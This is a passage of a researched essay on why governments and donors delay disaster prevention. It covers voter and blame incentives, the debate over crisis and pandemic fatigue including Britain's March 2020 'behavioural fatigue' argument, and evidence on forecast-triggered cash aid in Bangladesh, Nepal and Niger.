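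Other research suggests that information affects support for preparedness more than experience does. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and the median respondent gave preparedness 48 per cent. People who had been affected by a disaster did not favour preparedness more than others did. But support changed when the researchers told respondents what a measure would cost or how much damage it would prevent.

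The surveys and the election results are compatible if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. In that case, a politician who quietly strengthens a levee gains nothing, even in a county where most people would approve.

### Why rational voters might punish prevention

*Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) offers an explanation that does not assume voters are ignorant or short-sighted. In its mathematical model, only politicians know their own motives. Voters are certain that their leaders spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish any who spent more.

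An example with invented numbers shows how rational voters could end up in this position. Suppose 80 of every 100 leaders are honest and 20 would profit from inflated contracts. Voters cannot tell a useful flood barrier from a wasteful one until there is a flood. If they usually vote against leaders who spend more on prevention, perhaps only five of the honest leaders will do so. Corrupt leaders have more to gain, so perhaps ten of them will take the risk.

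Ten of the 15 leaders who spend more (67 per cent) are then corrupt, compared with ten of the other 85 (12 per cent). A voter who sees extra spending has good reason to suspect the leader, even if the country needs more prevention. Honest leaders expect this reaction and continue to hold back, so nobody has a reason to behave differently.

Some experimental evidence suggests that voters think this way. In *Who Do You Trust?* (2023), Andrews, Delton and Kline had students play a game for real money in which "citizens" could pay to prevent a disaster and a "leader" told them what prevention would cost. Citizens contributed less when the leader stood to gain by exaggerating. The worry is realistic. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes a mayor in Oklahoma who embezzled $4 million of disaster prevention money after giving few details of how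 he would use it. Andrews suggests that voters would be more trusting if governments committed the money to a specific plan in advance.

But fear of waste may not be strong enough to explain low spending on prevention. Respondents to the survey by Gilens and colleagues considered corruption a weaker reason than several others to prefer relief. Defence spending is also hard for voters to check, yet it remains popular. Healy and Malhotra found that voters seemed to ignore preparedness rather than clearly punish it.

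### What politicians believe about voters

Politicians may underestimate the demand for prevention. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022), a survey experiment with state legislators and members of the public, found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically think the public cares more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

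Federal spending is consistent with politicians believing that preparedness wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra found that a county received 1.8 per cent more relief for each extra percentage point it had given the president's party at the last election. They found no such link for preparedness spending.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of Gilens's co-authors, says officials are "wrong" to assume that voters will not reward prevention. This goes further than the evidence. Short adds that the spending must not be wasteful, that both parties should support it and that officials have to explain it. Politicians who expect no reward have little reason to explain the spending, and if they don't, voters probably won't reward them for it.

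Some governments prepare anyway. In *Shocks and Politics*, a study of 13 countries in Africa and South Asia, Bussell (2025) argues that rulers with a capable state prepare when earlier disasters have affected many people and a strong opposition could exploit another failure. She says people who have lived through a badly handled disaster can judge whether the government does better next time. Before a 2013 cyclone in the Indian state of Odisha, officials easily evacuated places that a severe cyclone had hit in 1999, but had to force some people elsewhere to leave.

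Willingness to evacuate is only indirect evidence of how people vote, and people can quickly forget a disaster. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters named flood and hurricane protection as their top concern. The two surveys were worded differently, so the real fall may have been smaller.

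### How officials weigh blame

Officials do not need votes, but they too may suffer more for acting than for waiting. For his 2012 study, Bailey interviewed 30 people from donor governments, aid agencies and early-warning bodies. If an official releases money and no crisis follows, others can easily trace the "waste" to that decision, whereas many donors share the blame if a crisis comes and the money is late. One agency worker who had tried to persuade donors to act early said, "We are asking these guys to put their jobs on the line".

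Suppose a needless response would harm an official's career three times as much as a share in a collective failure. Under the cost-loss rule, the official then has a personal interest in waiting until the probability of disaster is above 75 per cent. Even if the blame for both mistakes were equal, the threshold would be 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that served the public in the earlier example.

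Governments are also cautious because they set budgets before the warning arrives, and money spent early in the year is not available for a worse crisis later. Before the 2011 drought emergency in the Horn of Africa, staff in one agency's country office were slow to raise the alarm because they feared an emergency response would put them over budget. The agency had funding arrangements to avoid this, but the staff did not know about them.

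Divided responsibility also makes it easy to do nothing. In many aid agencies, staff in the affected country follow the warnings but headquarters decides whether to respond. Someone who has forwarded a warning by email may feel the job is done, while the recipient may get more than 100 emails a day. One of Bailey's interviewees said a lack of records made it impossible to tell who had decided against acting, or whether anyone had decided at all.

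Interviews are imperfect evidence of motives, and the remark about jobs came from someone who wanted donors' money. But the budget case shows that even people who are close to a crisis and don't doubt the forecast can hesitate for reasons unrelated to fatigue.

### Why donors and affected governments wait

Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, describes delay as often "politically rational" for governments. When ministers are unlikely to be blamed for acting late, waiting lets them avoid criticism for spending money on a crisis the public cannot yet see, and take credit for responding once it is visible. An interviewee in the 2012 study said that after media coverage of one emergency, a minister's office told officials to find "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon".

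A donor may also free-ride, waiting because it expects another donor to pay. Or it may be willing to pay but doubt that others will join in, and need a promise from them first because its own contribution may be too small to prevent the crisis. An agreement on how to share the cost could help in both cases.

Foreign policy can affect how donors respond more than the warning does. Donors responded slowly to Ethiopia's food crisis in 2000, when the country was at war with Eritrea, and much faster to the next one in 2003, when it had become a partner in the American "war on terror", though they may also have learned from the earlier delay. In Somalia in 2011, by contrast, counter-terrorism held back aid. Drury, Olson and Van Belle, whom Bailey cites, found that news coverage had only a marginal influence on whether the United States gave disaster aid between 1964 and 1995, and that whether the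 country was an ally mattered more.

Bailey reports that the governments of countries at risk may suppress a warning that challenges their record on hunger, or disregard one about communities with little political influence. They may also expect foreign donors to step in, which gives them less reason to prepare.

### Democracy, the press and famine

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He reasoned that newspapers report hunger that officials would rather hide, and that leaders who face elections and critics have a strong incentive not to ignore it.

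India is Amartya Sen's best-known example of how democracy and a free press help prevent famine. In 1943, under British rule, a famine in Bengal killed perhaps three million people. India has had severe droughts since independence in 1947 but no famine on that scale. During a drought in the early 1970s, the state of Maharashtra employed millions of people on public works so that they could buy food. In China, tens of millions of people died in the famine of 1958 to 1961, while local officials reported inflated harvests and no free press could contradict them.

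Other evidence supports Sen's explanation. In democracies, leaders are more likely to lose power after a natural disaster that kills many people, but less deadly disasters have little effect. Where leaders depend on a small group of supporters, the number of deaths matters much less. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found in 2002 that politicians in India responded more strongly to crises where the media were more active.

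But the effect of democracy is hard to separate from that of peace and wealth, since democracies tend to have more of both. The claim also depends on what counts as a democracy. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when war and famine killed very large numbers of people in the south. Most of the victims lived in areas where the government was fighting a rebellion, so it had little to fear from their votes.

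The same limit applies to international aid. Sen's argument works when the people in danger can vote against the government that could save them. Somalis facing famine could not vote in American or British elections, so their suffering affected those elections only if it moved voters there.

Democracies also tolerate harms that attract less attention than famine. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze noted in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was much higher than China's. They calculated that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than the Chinese famine had caused. Chronic hunger rarely makes news because it changes little from day to day.

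Early warnings have a similar problem, because they come when there is little visible harm to report. One aid worker told Bailey how hard it was to persuade a reporter to visit Niger before the food crisis of 2010, when there were no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to show. A free press and an elected government did not prevent Britain's delay in responding to Covid-19 in February 2020, when few people there were yet ill.

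News coverage can still make politicians more willing to pay for prevention. Gilens and colleagues describe an experiment by Mullin and Hansen in which some local officials learned that a newspaper had covered a flood caused by failing infrastructure. These officials were more likely than others to support repairs that required a large tax increase, although the first flood had already happened.

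## Crisis fatigue: what it is and whether it slows governments

Blame, budgets and elections can delay a government even when nobody in it is tired. Crisis fatigue is a separate, popular explanation for delay, but people use the term for several different things. In *Our Crisis Fatigue Crisis and the Politics of Coronavirus*, Flinders (2020) used it for both the tiredness that comes from constant fear and repeated warnings and the loss of trust in politicians as one crisis follows another.

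Flinders, a political scientist at the University of Sheffield, suggested that two decades of terrorism, financial crisis and epidemics might have made the public immune to warnings, which would explain why some people were ignoring advice to stay at home in April 2020. He gave no data, and fewer people were ignoring the advice than he thought. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, the "Stay at Home" campaign was effective at getting people to comply with the first lockdown.

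Discussions of crisis fatigue tend to mix four claims that need different evidence: that a new worry displaces an old one, that people tire of an emergency that goes on too long, that repeated warnings lose their effect, and that donors and governments grow weary. Only the last claim is directly about official action. The other three are about the public and matter here only if public fatigue changes what governments do.

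### Whether one worry displaces another

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about one danger falls when concern about another rises. Research after the 2008 recession seemed to support her, finding that more people had come to doubt that climate change was real or serious. COVID-19 offered a better test, since it gave nearly everyone a new worry at the same time.

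*Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) reports two surveys of the same 1,858 UK residents, one in April 2019 and the other in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. If worry about the virus had displaced worry about the climate, people should have rated climate change as less serious in the second survey. Their answers to three of the four questions about seriousness did not change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and that people cause it rose very slightly. Asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the world, 55 per cent chose climate change and 33 per cent chose COVID-19. When asked about the UK alone, respondents were almost evenly split between the two.

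People did talk about the climate less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million UK tweets, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020. This probably reflects a real fall in attention, because extra tweets about the virus could have caused the whole drop only if they had more than doubled the total number of tweets, and just 1.5 per cent of tweets contained the word "covid".

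Sisco (2020) found a similar difference between attention and worry in about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As worry about COVID-19 grew, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry about them less. Sisco concluded that people's attention is limited, and found no sign of a similar limit on worry.

Other research suggests that a new crisis can reduce worry about climate change. Tweets about climate change became less fearful and angry as COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, according to the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022). But the people who tweeted about the climate during the pandemic may not have been the same people who did so before it, whereas Evensen and colleagues questioned the same people twice. The 2025 review *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence as mixed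 and mentions research in which worry about the climate fell during armed conflicts.

The British panel has weaknesses too. It measured people's beliefs about climate change more than how much climate change troubled them. The 14 months between the two rounds also included school strikes and the Australian bushfires, which might have raised concern while the pandemic lowered it. This offsetting effect is unlikely to explain the whole result, because people who had heard of those events changed their views no more than people who hadn't.

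Even a real fall in concern is not necessarily a sign of fatigue. Someone facing a deadly virus may sensibly deal with that first and return to other dangers later. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* lists this possibility as "rational prioritization".

None of these studies measured what governments did about the climate in 2020. China promised that September to become carbon neutral by 2060, and in December Britain and the European Union both set tougher emissions targets for 2030. A government can announce a target well before it does much to meet it, so these announcements are only weak evidence that climate policy remained a priority. But if the pandemic had left ministers unable to think about other dangers, they would probably not have set new targets during its first year.

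### Whether people tire of a long emergency

Researchers disagree about what pandemic fatigue is. In 2020 the WHO's European office described it as a loss of motivation to take precautions or look for information. *Expressions of pandemic fatigue on digital platforms* reports that others have measured it by a fall in precautions. Using that same fall as evidence that fatigue caused people to take fewer precautions is circular. People may have relaxed because the danger seemed to have passed or because they had to go back to work.

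*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) tracked people's behaviour in 2020 before vaccines were available, using 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries and phone location data from 124. It adjusted for how strict each government's rules were and compared later behaviour with behaviour in the 30 days after each country's first compulsory measure.

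| Behaviour | Change after 5–6 months | Change by the last period measured |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask (five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Time spent at home (percentage points) | −6.8 | −6.0 |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (percentage points) | +19.3 | +15.6 |

People kept their distance less as the months passed, but the decline partly reversed around October and November, when fatigue alone should have made it continue. Mask wearing rose throughout, so people had not stopped caring about the virus. They cut back on the most burdensome precautions and adopted an easy one. When Petherick and colleagues adjusted for trends in deaths, online searches about COVID-19 and the weather, the dip and recovery in distancing became shallower but did not disappear. They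 do not claim to know what caused this pattern.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury, who both advised the British government, objected in January 2021 that talk of fatigue misrepresented the public. They said that most people were still following most of the rules, and that where compliance was poor, as with self-isolation, it was usually because people could not afford to stay at home. The Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a unit of the British government, notes that Britain offered no financial support for self-isolation until autumn 2020. It also repeats Reicher's point that tired people do not always stop, just as runners carry on even though running is hard work.

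Psychologists at the universities of Copenhagen, Erfurt and Vienna take fatigue more seriously. They avoided the circular definition by designing a questionnaire that measures fatigue separately from behaviour, and concluded that a long pandemic exhausts people so much that they become less likely to follow health advice, according to the University of Erfurt's *New Research Findings on the Causes and Consequences of Pandemic Fatigue*. This is compatible with Reicher and Drury's position if most tired people still comply.

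Frederik Jørgensen and colleagues studied the political effects of fatigue using surveys from seven European countries and the United States in 2020 and 2021. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support* reports their finding that fatigue grew with time and with the strictness of the rules, and also when the pandemic became less severe. Their 2022 paper linked fatigue to political discontent, including support for protests and belief in conspiracy theories. Some of the fatigue they measured may have been a reasonable judgement that strict rules no longer suited a milder phase of the pandemic. The discontent could have put pressure on ministers, but the surveys do not show that any government changed course because of it.

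### Whether repeated warnings dull attention

Warning fatigue is hard to separate from the false-alarm effect, because many repeated warnings are also false alarms. In *Warning Fatigue*, Mackie (2013) studied people in fire-prone parts of Australia, where agencies warn of bushfires every year but a major disaster comes only once in ten or twenty years. After two rounds of interviews, she designed a questionnaire and used it to follow residents through the fire season from November 2011 to April 2012.

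Mackie found that fatigue was highest in November and lowest in April, the opposite of what would be expected if each warning wore people down a little. Bushfire CRC's *Warning fatigue is not a myth* links this result to "unofficial" warnings, such as winter media reports about the coming fire season. People were already tired of the subject when the fire agencies issued their first official warnings.

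Mackie inferred this explanation from the timing and from what people told her in the survey. A comparison between areas with more and less winter coverage would have been stronger evidence. Fatigue may also have fallen simply because hot weather and actual fires make a warning easier to take seriously. But if she is right, an agency cannot prevent fatigue just by issuing fewer warnings, because it does not control what journalists and campaigners publish.

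Her questionnaire covered trust and credibility, over-warning, false alarms, scepticism and helplessness. Only over-warning is warning fatigue in the strict sense. Someone could get a high score from hearing too many warnings or from never having believed the fire service, so the results can't show how much of the effect came from repetition alone.

Mackie also describes how the idea of warning fatigue can cause delay. Emergency managers who worry about panicking or over-warning the public may be tempted to issue a warning late or play down how bad the disaster could be. They would then act late because they expected fatigue, even if nobody was tired of warnings yet.

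### Whether donors tire

Many aid workers believe that donors lose interest in old crises, but the figures people usually cite for this are poor evidence. One is the share of UN humanitarian appeals that donors fund, which can fall even when they give more, if requests grow faster than donations. The UN asked for roughly four times as much in 2022 as in 2013, while donors gave about three and a half times as much, so the share they covered fell from around 65 per cent to 58 per cent.

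Comparing how donors fund different crises in the same year would remove the effect of changing budgets. If donors tire, they should give less per person in need to an emergency in its tenth year than to an equally severe one in its first. In 2022, donors funded the appeal for Ukraine much more fully than those for most older emergencies. That gap could reflect fatigue, but it could also reflect the war's threat to the security of the European governments that were paying. Somalia is a counterexample, because several warnings there brought in large sums even though the emergency was a long one.

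If fatigue caused aid cuts, they should come gradually and affect the oldest crises most. The American freeze on foreign aid in January 2025 affected old and new emergencies at once, within days of a change of president. The new administration's objection to foreign aid in general explains this better than weariness with any particular famine. Voters' weariness with foreign commitments may have helped to elect that administration, but this is a much broader claim than donor fatigue and cannot be tested with aid totals.

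Donor fatigue is plausible, but these sources do not show how much money it has cost. A convincing study would have to compare crises of different ages while allowing for severity, access and foreign policy, and published funding totals do not do this. Bailey's interviews are some help, but they point to budgets and fear of blame as well as weariness.

### How public fatigue could reach a cabinet

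Public fatigue could affect government action through voters, news coverage, or the limit on how many issues a cabinet can handle at once.

The most obvious way fatigue could slow governments is through voters. *Credible Threat* reports that people who see a greater threat from a pandemic or climate change are more willing to support government spending on research to reduce it. If fatigue makes a danger seem smaller, support for that spending could fall. However, the study did not follow people as they became fatigued, and it measured opinions rather than budgets.

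China in 2022 is probably the clearest case of public exhaustion affecting policy, although the public there had no vote on it. The government kept up its lockdowns and mass testing through most of the year. Protests broke out in several cities in late November, and in early December it dropped most of the restrictions. It had other reasons too, since the Omicron variant was spreading despite the controls and the economy was suffering. The case also concerns the end of a long response, and fatigue seems much more likely to explain why a government gives up after three years than why it does nothing for three months after a warning.

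News coverage is the second route. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which experts know about a problem before a dramatic event alarms the public. At first people are confident that the government can solve it. They then realise how much a solution would cost, and their interest declines as some become discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. Another issue then replaces it. Downs thought that the agencies and programmes created at the height of public interest often outlast it and can continue to have an effect.

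Some of the best evidence that news affects government action comes from Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg's (2007) study of the American response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief if a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or at another time when the news was crowded. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief. The Olympics do not affect how much help the victims need, so lost news coverage is the likely explanation. This makes the study more persuasive than the research Bailey cites, in which coverage had only a marginal influence on American aid. But it shows the effect of competing news rather than fatigue, since two weeks of sport cannot have exhausted American officials.

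In *The Politics of Attention* (2005), the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argue that government departments can work on thousands of problems in parallel, but a president or cabinet can deal with only a few at a time. A problem may therefore wait for years while evidence accumulates, then receive a sudden, very large response. They found this pattern in the American federal budget, where most programmes change little from year to year and a few change enormously. The sudden rise in aid to Somalia in 2011 looks similar.

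A cabinet that is only short of time can be expected to act once a rival issue is out of the way or somebody forces the problem on to its agenda, whereas a tired cabinet can be expected to stay slow even when it has time. Neither description fits Britain in February 2020 very well. The virus was too new for ministers to be tired of it. They had been busy with the country's departure from the European Union on 31 January, but government activity then slowed for the school holiday, which does not suggest a shortage of time.

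### "Behavioural fatigue" in Britain, March 2020

Britain is the best-documented case in which the idea of fatigue influenced when a government acted. The officials involved expected the public to become tired, though they did not think it was tired already, and they gave this expectation as a reason to wait.

At a press conference on 9 March, Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, argued that if the government acted too early, people would "understandably get fatigued". Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, repeated the argument three days later. *Behavioral Fatigue* (Harvey, 2020) examined the basis for this claim. The minutes of the SAGE meeting on 13 March record that the evidence on quarantine was "not strong but the effect is intuitive", and that there was no comparable evidence for social distancing. By 16 March, 681 behavioural scientists, including Harvey,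 had signed an open letter asking the government to share its evidence or reconsider, but the government produced no evidence.

Nobody admitted introducing the idea. Robert West, a member of the behavioural science group that advised SAGE, said it "certainly didn't come from" that group, according to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*. The Behavioural Insights Team also denied introducing it. Harvey quotes press reports in which a senior official named Whitty as the main advocate and said Whitty was thinking partly of patients who do not finish their medicine. But patients stop taking medicine for many reasons, such as forgetting a dose or feeling better, and Harvey found no evidence that fatigue is one of them.

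If people will put up with restrictions for only a limited number of weeks, that can be a reason to impose them sooner when an epidemic is growing fast. The argument for saving those weeks for the peak had some logic, but waiting means restrictions have to last longer. Suppose that infections double every three and a half days without restrictions and halve every two weeks with them. A government that waits one week starts with four times as many infections, and it then needs four more weeks of restrictions to get back to the level at which it could have begun.

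The original plan was to slow the epidemic, not suppress it, so Whitty and Vallance were looking for the best moment to flatten a single peak. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* says they advised until 14 and 15 March that restrictions should wait until nearer the peak, and had not realised that hospitals would probably be overwhelmed before then.

The Covid inquiry found that the concern about behavioural fatigue "had no grounding in behavioural science and proved damaging", as quoted by the science writer Philip Ball in *The lessons we need to learn from the Covid inquiry*. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, adds that the government had several separate teams working on behaviour and communications, so accountability for advice, including the advice on fatigue, was sometimes lacking.

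It is harder to say how much delay the idea caused. The Irish Times (2025) even links it to the "lost month" of February, reporting that worries about long-term compliance shaped the government's early strategy. The inquiry's own summary does not list behavioural fatigue among the causes of the slow start. Whitty raised it publicly on 9 March, and the advisers had changed their minds by about the 15th, roughly a week before the lockdown. The fatigue argument can therefore explain several days of delay in mid-March better than the weeks before or the final week, though several days mattered a great deal by then.

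The concern about fatigue seems more likely to have been a sincere mistake than an excuse, though Harvey considers the possibility that ministers used it to justify a delay they wanted for other reasons, such as Boris Johnson's dislike of restricting people's freedom. The inquiry criticised the concern as part of the scientific advice, and Whitty voiced it before the delay became a scandal. Johnson certainly had a reason to emphasise it later, and he told the inquiry that both advisers had warned him of it "repeatedly".

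Sweden's state epidemiologist similarly argued that there was little reason to take measures a country could keep up only briefly. *Flagging vs rising adherence*, an account of the research by Petherick and colleagues, notes that several governments that were slow to respond had cited doubts about whether citizens would stick to the rules. Those doubts may have delayed action in countries besides Britain, but the evidence for those countries is thinner.

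Harvey also overstates his case when he concludes that behavioural fatigue is not a real phenomenon, because his own review found too little direct evidence either for or against it. For example, 13 surveys in Hong Kong during the 2009 swine flu pandemic showed that people gradually kept their distance less, but they had also become less worried about infection, so fatigue may not have been the cause. The Behavioural Insights Team cites records from American cities in 1918 and 1919 in which compliance was high at first and began to fall only in later lockdowns. Such evidence did not justify delaying a first lockdown, though it might have justified concern about compliance with a third.

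### Tiredness or distrust

Much of what people call fatigue may be distrust. Tired people should recover after a rest and be about equally unresponsive to any speaker. People who distrust the government may ignore ministers but still listen to their doctor or neighbours, and a rest would not change that.

In May 2020 newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had travelled to County Durham during the lockdown. Daisy Fancourt and colleagues at University College London, who were surveying tens of thousands of people at the time, found that confidence in the government fell sharply in England after the story broke. People in Scotland and Wales lost less confidence in their own devolved governments. All three nations had been in lockdown for the same length of time, so fatigue cannot easily explain the difference.

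This evidence is about confidence and only indirectly about behaviour. Pagel argues in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic* that mistrust did lower compliance. Reicher (2023) told the inquiry in *Witness Statement of Professor Stephen Reicher* that the government had largely ignored its behavioural advisers and misunderstood public psychology. Both were prominent critics of the government. Petherick and colleagues' international data give their view some support, since distancing declined less in countries where people trust one another, but this is trust between citizens rather than trust in ministers.

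Tiredness can also produce distrust, which makes the two harder to separate. *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* followed individuals in four Western democracies during the first year of the pandemic. As a person felt more burdened, their support for the political system fell and they became more likely to believe misinformation, but their solidarity with other people did not fall. They seem to have blamed the authorities rather than each other, so Flinders may have been right to connect tiredness with distrust.

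New Zealanders had a similar argument in 2026. In June, Wellington declared a local emergency and ordered evacuations because forecasters expected dangerous swells. A buoy recorded a wave of around 10 metres and hundreds of people left their homes, but the damage was limited, and commentators asked whether an overreaction would create "emergency warning fatigue". In *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems*, Eaves, Dyer and Renwick say "institutional trust fatigue" is a better description. They argue that false alarms generally do little harm if people understand the basis for the warning, and that the greater danger is warnings getting drawn into a political dispute about whether the authorities are competent or overbearing.

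Their main example is from April, when the remains of cyclone Vaianu approached the North Island and forecasters issued a widespread red warning. Some councils in the Hawke's Bay region declared emergencies, but one mayor refused and suggested the country was becoming "woke" about such declarations. The episode shows an official declining to act, but it cannot show how the public reacted, because Eaves and colleagues give no figures on whether residents paid less attention to later warnings. The mayor's remark suggests political objection more than exhaustion, although the mayor may also have judged the local danger too small to justify an emergency.

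## Tying money and duties to a warning level in advance

When each warning calls for a new decision, an official who is tired, afraid of blame or short of money can put off acting. Some governments and aid agencies now decide beforehand. They choose a pre-agreed trigger, a threshold at which a specified action or payment follows. They also write down who will do what and set the money aside. Aid agencies use the term "anticipatory action" for releasing help on a forecast, before the main harm occurs. American water and banking rules work similarly, but impose duties instead of releasing aid.

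### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

The best-studied scheme sent cash to poor families along the Jamuna River in July 2020. The UN's emergency relief coordinator approved the plan only on 26 June, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. Eight days later, the river forecast reached the first of the plan's two triggers, so the plan would have been too late for the flood if approval had taken slightly longer.

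The first trigger was a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 per cent chance that the river would stay above a one-in-five-year flow for three days. When forecasters issued it on 4 July, the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million for agencies to prepare, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data. The WFP began telephoning families on existing lists of poor households to check their details. The second trigger was a forecast, five days ahead, that the water would rise 0.85 metres above the government's danger level. Forecasters issued it on 11 July, which committed the WFP to paying.

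The first payments went out on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the main river gauge. Recipients got the money an average of about seven days before the water peaked in their villages. In the 2019 flood, similar payments arrived 100 days after the peak. Each family received 4,500 taka, or about $53, enough for roughly two weeks' food.

Because the WFP moved quickly, it had time to contract only one mobile-money company and could not pay families without a working account with that company. It had aimed to reach 40,000 households but paid 23,434.

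That restriction gave researchers a comparison group. For *The Importance of Being Early?*, Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) surveyed 6,803 households that the WFP had paid and 2,235 unpaid households on the same lists, 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. Children had eaten three meals the day before in about 84 per cent of paid households and 80 per cent of unpaid ones. Paid households rated their lives at about 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 2.0 for unpaid households. Paid households were also more likely to have moved their animals to safety, and they lost fewer of them.

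The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In a smaller survey five months later, 29 per cent of unpaid households recalled an adult going a whole day without food, and paid households were 62 per cent less likely to report this. By then the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in paid households were still eating better.

The study was not a randomised trial. Families with a working account were slightly better educated and may have differed in ways the survey did not cover. The study also compared early cash with no cash, so it could not test whether $53 before a flood does more good than $53 afterwards.

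### Trials of early against later aid

In *Fast Action for Floods*, Christian, Dunsch and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of payment timing by randomly assigning 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive the same sum either within days of a flood peak or at least a month later. The payments were worth $115 in Nepal in 2022 and $41 in Bangladesh in 2024.

Before the second group was paid, the early group was 4.2 percentage points more likely to have an acceptable diet and was less depressed. Once both groups had the money, their diets and well-being were about the same, and remained so in the last survey. Christian and colleagues still count the early payment as an overall gain, because the early group was better off for some weeks and no worse off later.

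The early payments began two days before the peak in Bangladesh but two days after it in Nepal, so the Nepal half of the trial was a test of fast relief. The paper gives both 18 June and 4 July 2024 as the date of the Bangladeshi trigger. If the earlier date is right, the money took 16 days to arrive.

A trial in Mongolia had a weaker result. Randomly chosen herders received cash during the winter of 2020–21, when risk models had predicted a medium to very high risk of extreme conditions. *Impacts of anticipatory cash transfers in the context of weather disasters*, by Mogge, Roeckert and Krähnert, found no overall effect on livestock, income, investment or consumption. But poorer herders kept more animals and ate better, according to *From forecasts to action*, a summary by RWI, the German institute that ran the study. The extreme weather reached only a third of the study area, which may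 explain why the average effect was too small to detect.

*Acting early, but to what end?*, written by Mercy Corps practitioners for Anticipation Hub, argues that early cash protects livelihoods only when families can do something useful with it before the disaster. In Somalia, for example, a single large payment before a drought reduced livestock losses, while the same kind of aid paid in instalments did not. This fits the flood results, since $41 buys food but is too little to strengthen a house.

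### Drought triggers in Niger and Kenya

Because a drought develops over months, a government can use several triggers and correct a mistake made at one stage when it reaches the next. A flood leaves time for only one or two triggers, a few days apart.

Niger began such a scheme in 2021. The World Bank's *Tackling food insecurity with satellites and cash* explains that the government uses satellite data to estimate how far rainfall has met the needs of crops, and pays households when the estimate at the end of the growing season is 10 per cent below its long-term median. This first happened in November 2021, and 15,400 households received monthly payments from March 2022, three to five months before the usual aid would have come.

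The satellite figure supplements the older system. According to the World Bank's *Responding faster to droughts with satellites and adaptive social protection in Niger*, the government normally uses food security figures published in March to plan aid for the lean season, which starts in June. Officials can therefore use the March figures to add places that the satellite missed. They still took four months to turn the November trigger into payments, although the scheme no longer required a political decision.

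Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme uses graded triggers. It pays a regular sum to the poorest households in several dry northern counties. When satellites show that vegetation is in severe drought, the programme extends payments to more households, and in extreme drought to still more households.

*The Earlier the Better?* (Pople, Premand and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Niger that compared large payments before the lean season with the usual aid during it. The early payments did more for people's economic welfare and state of mind before and during the lean season, but the advantage disappeared once the season ended, and the researchers found no discernible effect on livelihoods. An older trial, described in Concern Worldwide's *Evidence from a cash transfer project in Niger*, compared paying the same total over six months from April with paying it over four months from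 June. The earlier start gave families more food for a while but did not reduce acute malnutrition among young children.

Together, the trials provide evidence that early cash shortens a period of hunger. There is much less evidence that it prevents lasting damage.

### Whether early action saves money

Advocates often say that early action costs less and is more humane. Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* reports returns 1.5 to 2 times those of aid after the event, but cautions that calculation methods vary widely. The UN's emergency fund says the operational cost of the 2020 Bangladesh payments was half that of its 2019 response, but this compares only two floods.

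Most of these estimates come from models. An analyst estimates what early aid costs, what late aid costs, and how much of the late aid the early aid would make unnecessary. Let E be the cost of early aid per household, R the cost of late relief, r the share of that relief which early aid replaces, and p the probability of disaster. By the cost-loss rule, early aid saves money on average when

p > E ÷ (r × R).

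Suppose early aid costs $50 and late relief costs $150. If early aid replaces all the relief, it saves money when the probability of a crisis is above 33 per cent. If it replaces only half, the probability has to be above 67 per cent. This threshold therefore depends heavily on the share of relief that early aid replaces, which the analyst usually has to assume.

The trials provide little evidence about r. Christian and colleagues gave both groups the same sum, so they showed that a given amount of money does somewhat more good when it arrives early, but they did not show that a smaller amount would be enough. Many models also count a family's surviving goats as a saving, but the goats benefit the family and do not return money to the donor's budget.

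But the models may overstate the cost of a false alarm. Pople and colleagues point out that if no flood comes, the cash has still gone to poor people, who will mostly spend it on food. An unnecessary evacuation has no comparable benefit. Cash is therefore one of the easiest measures to tie to an uncertain forecast.

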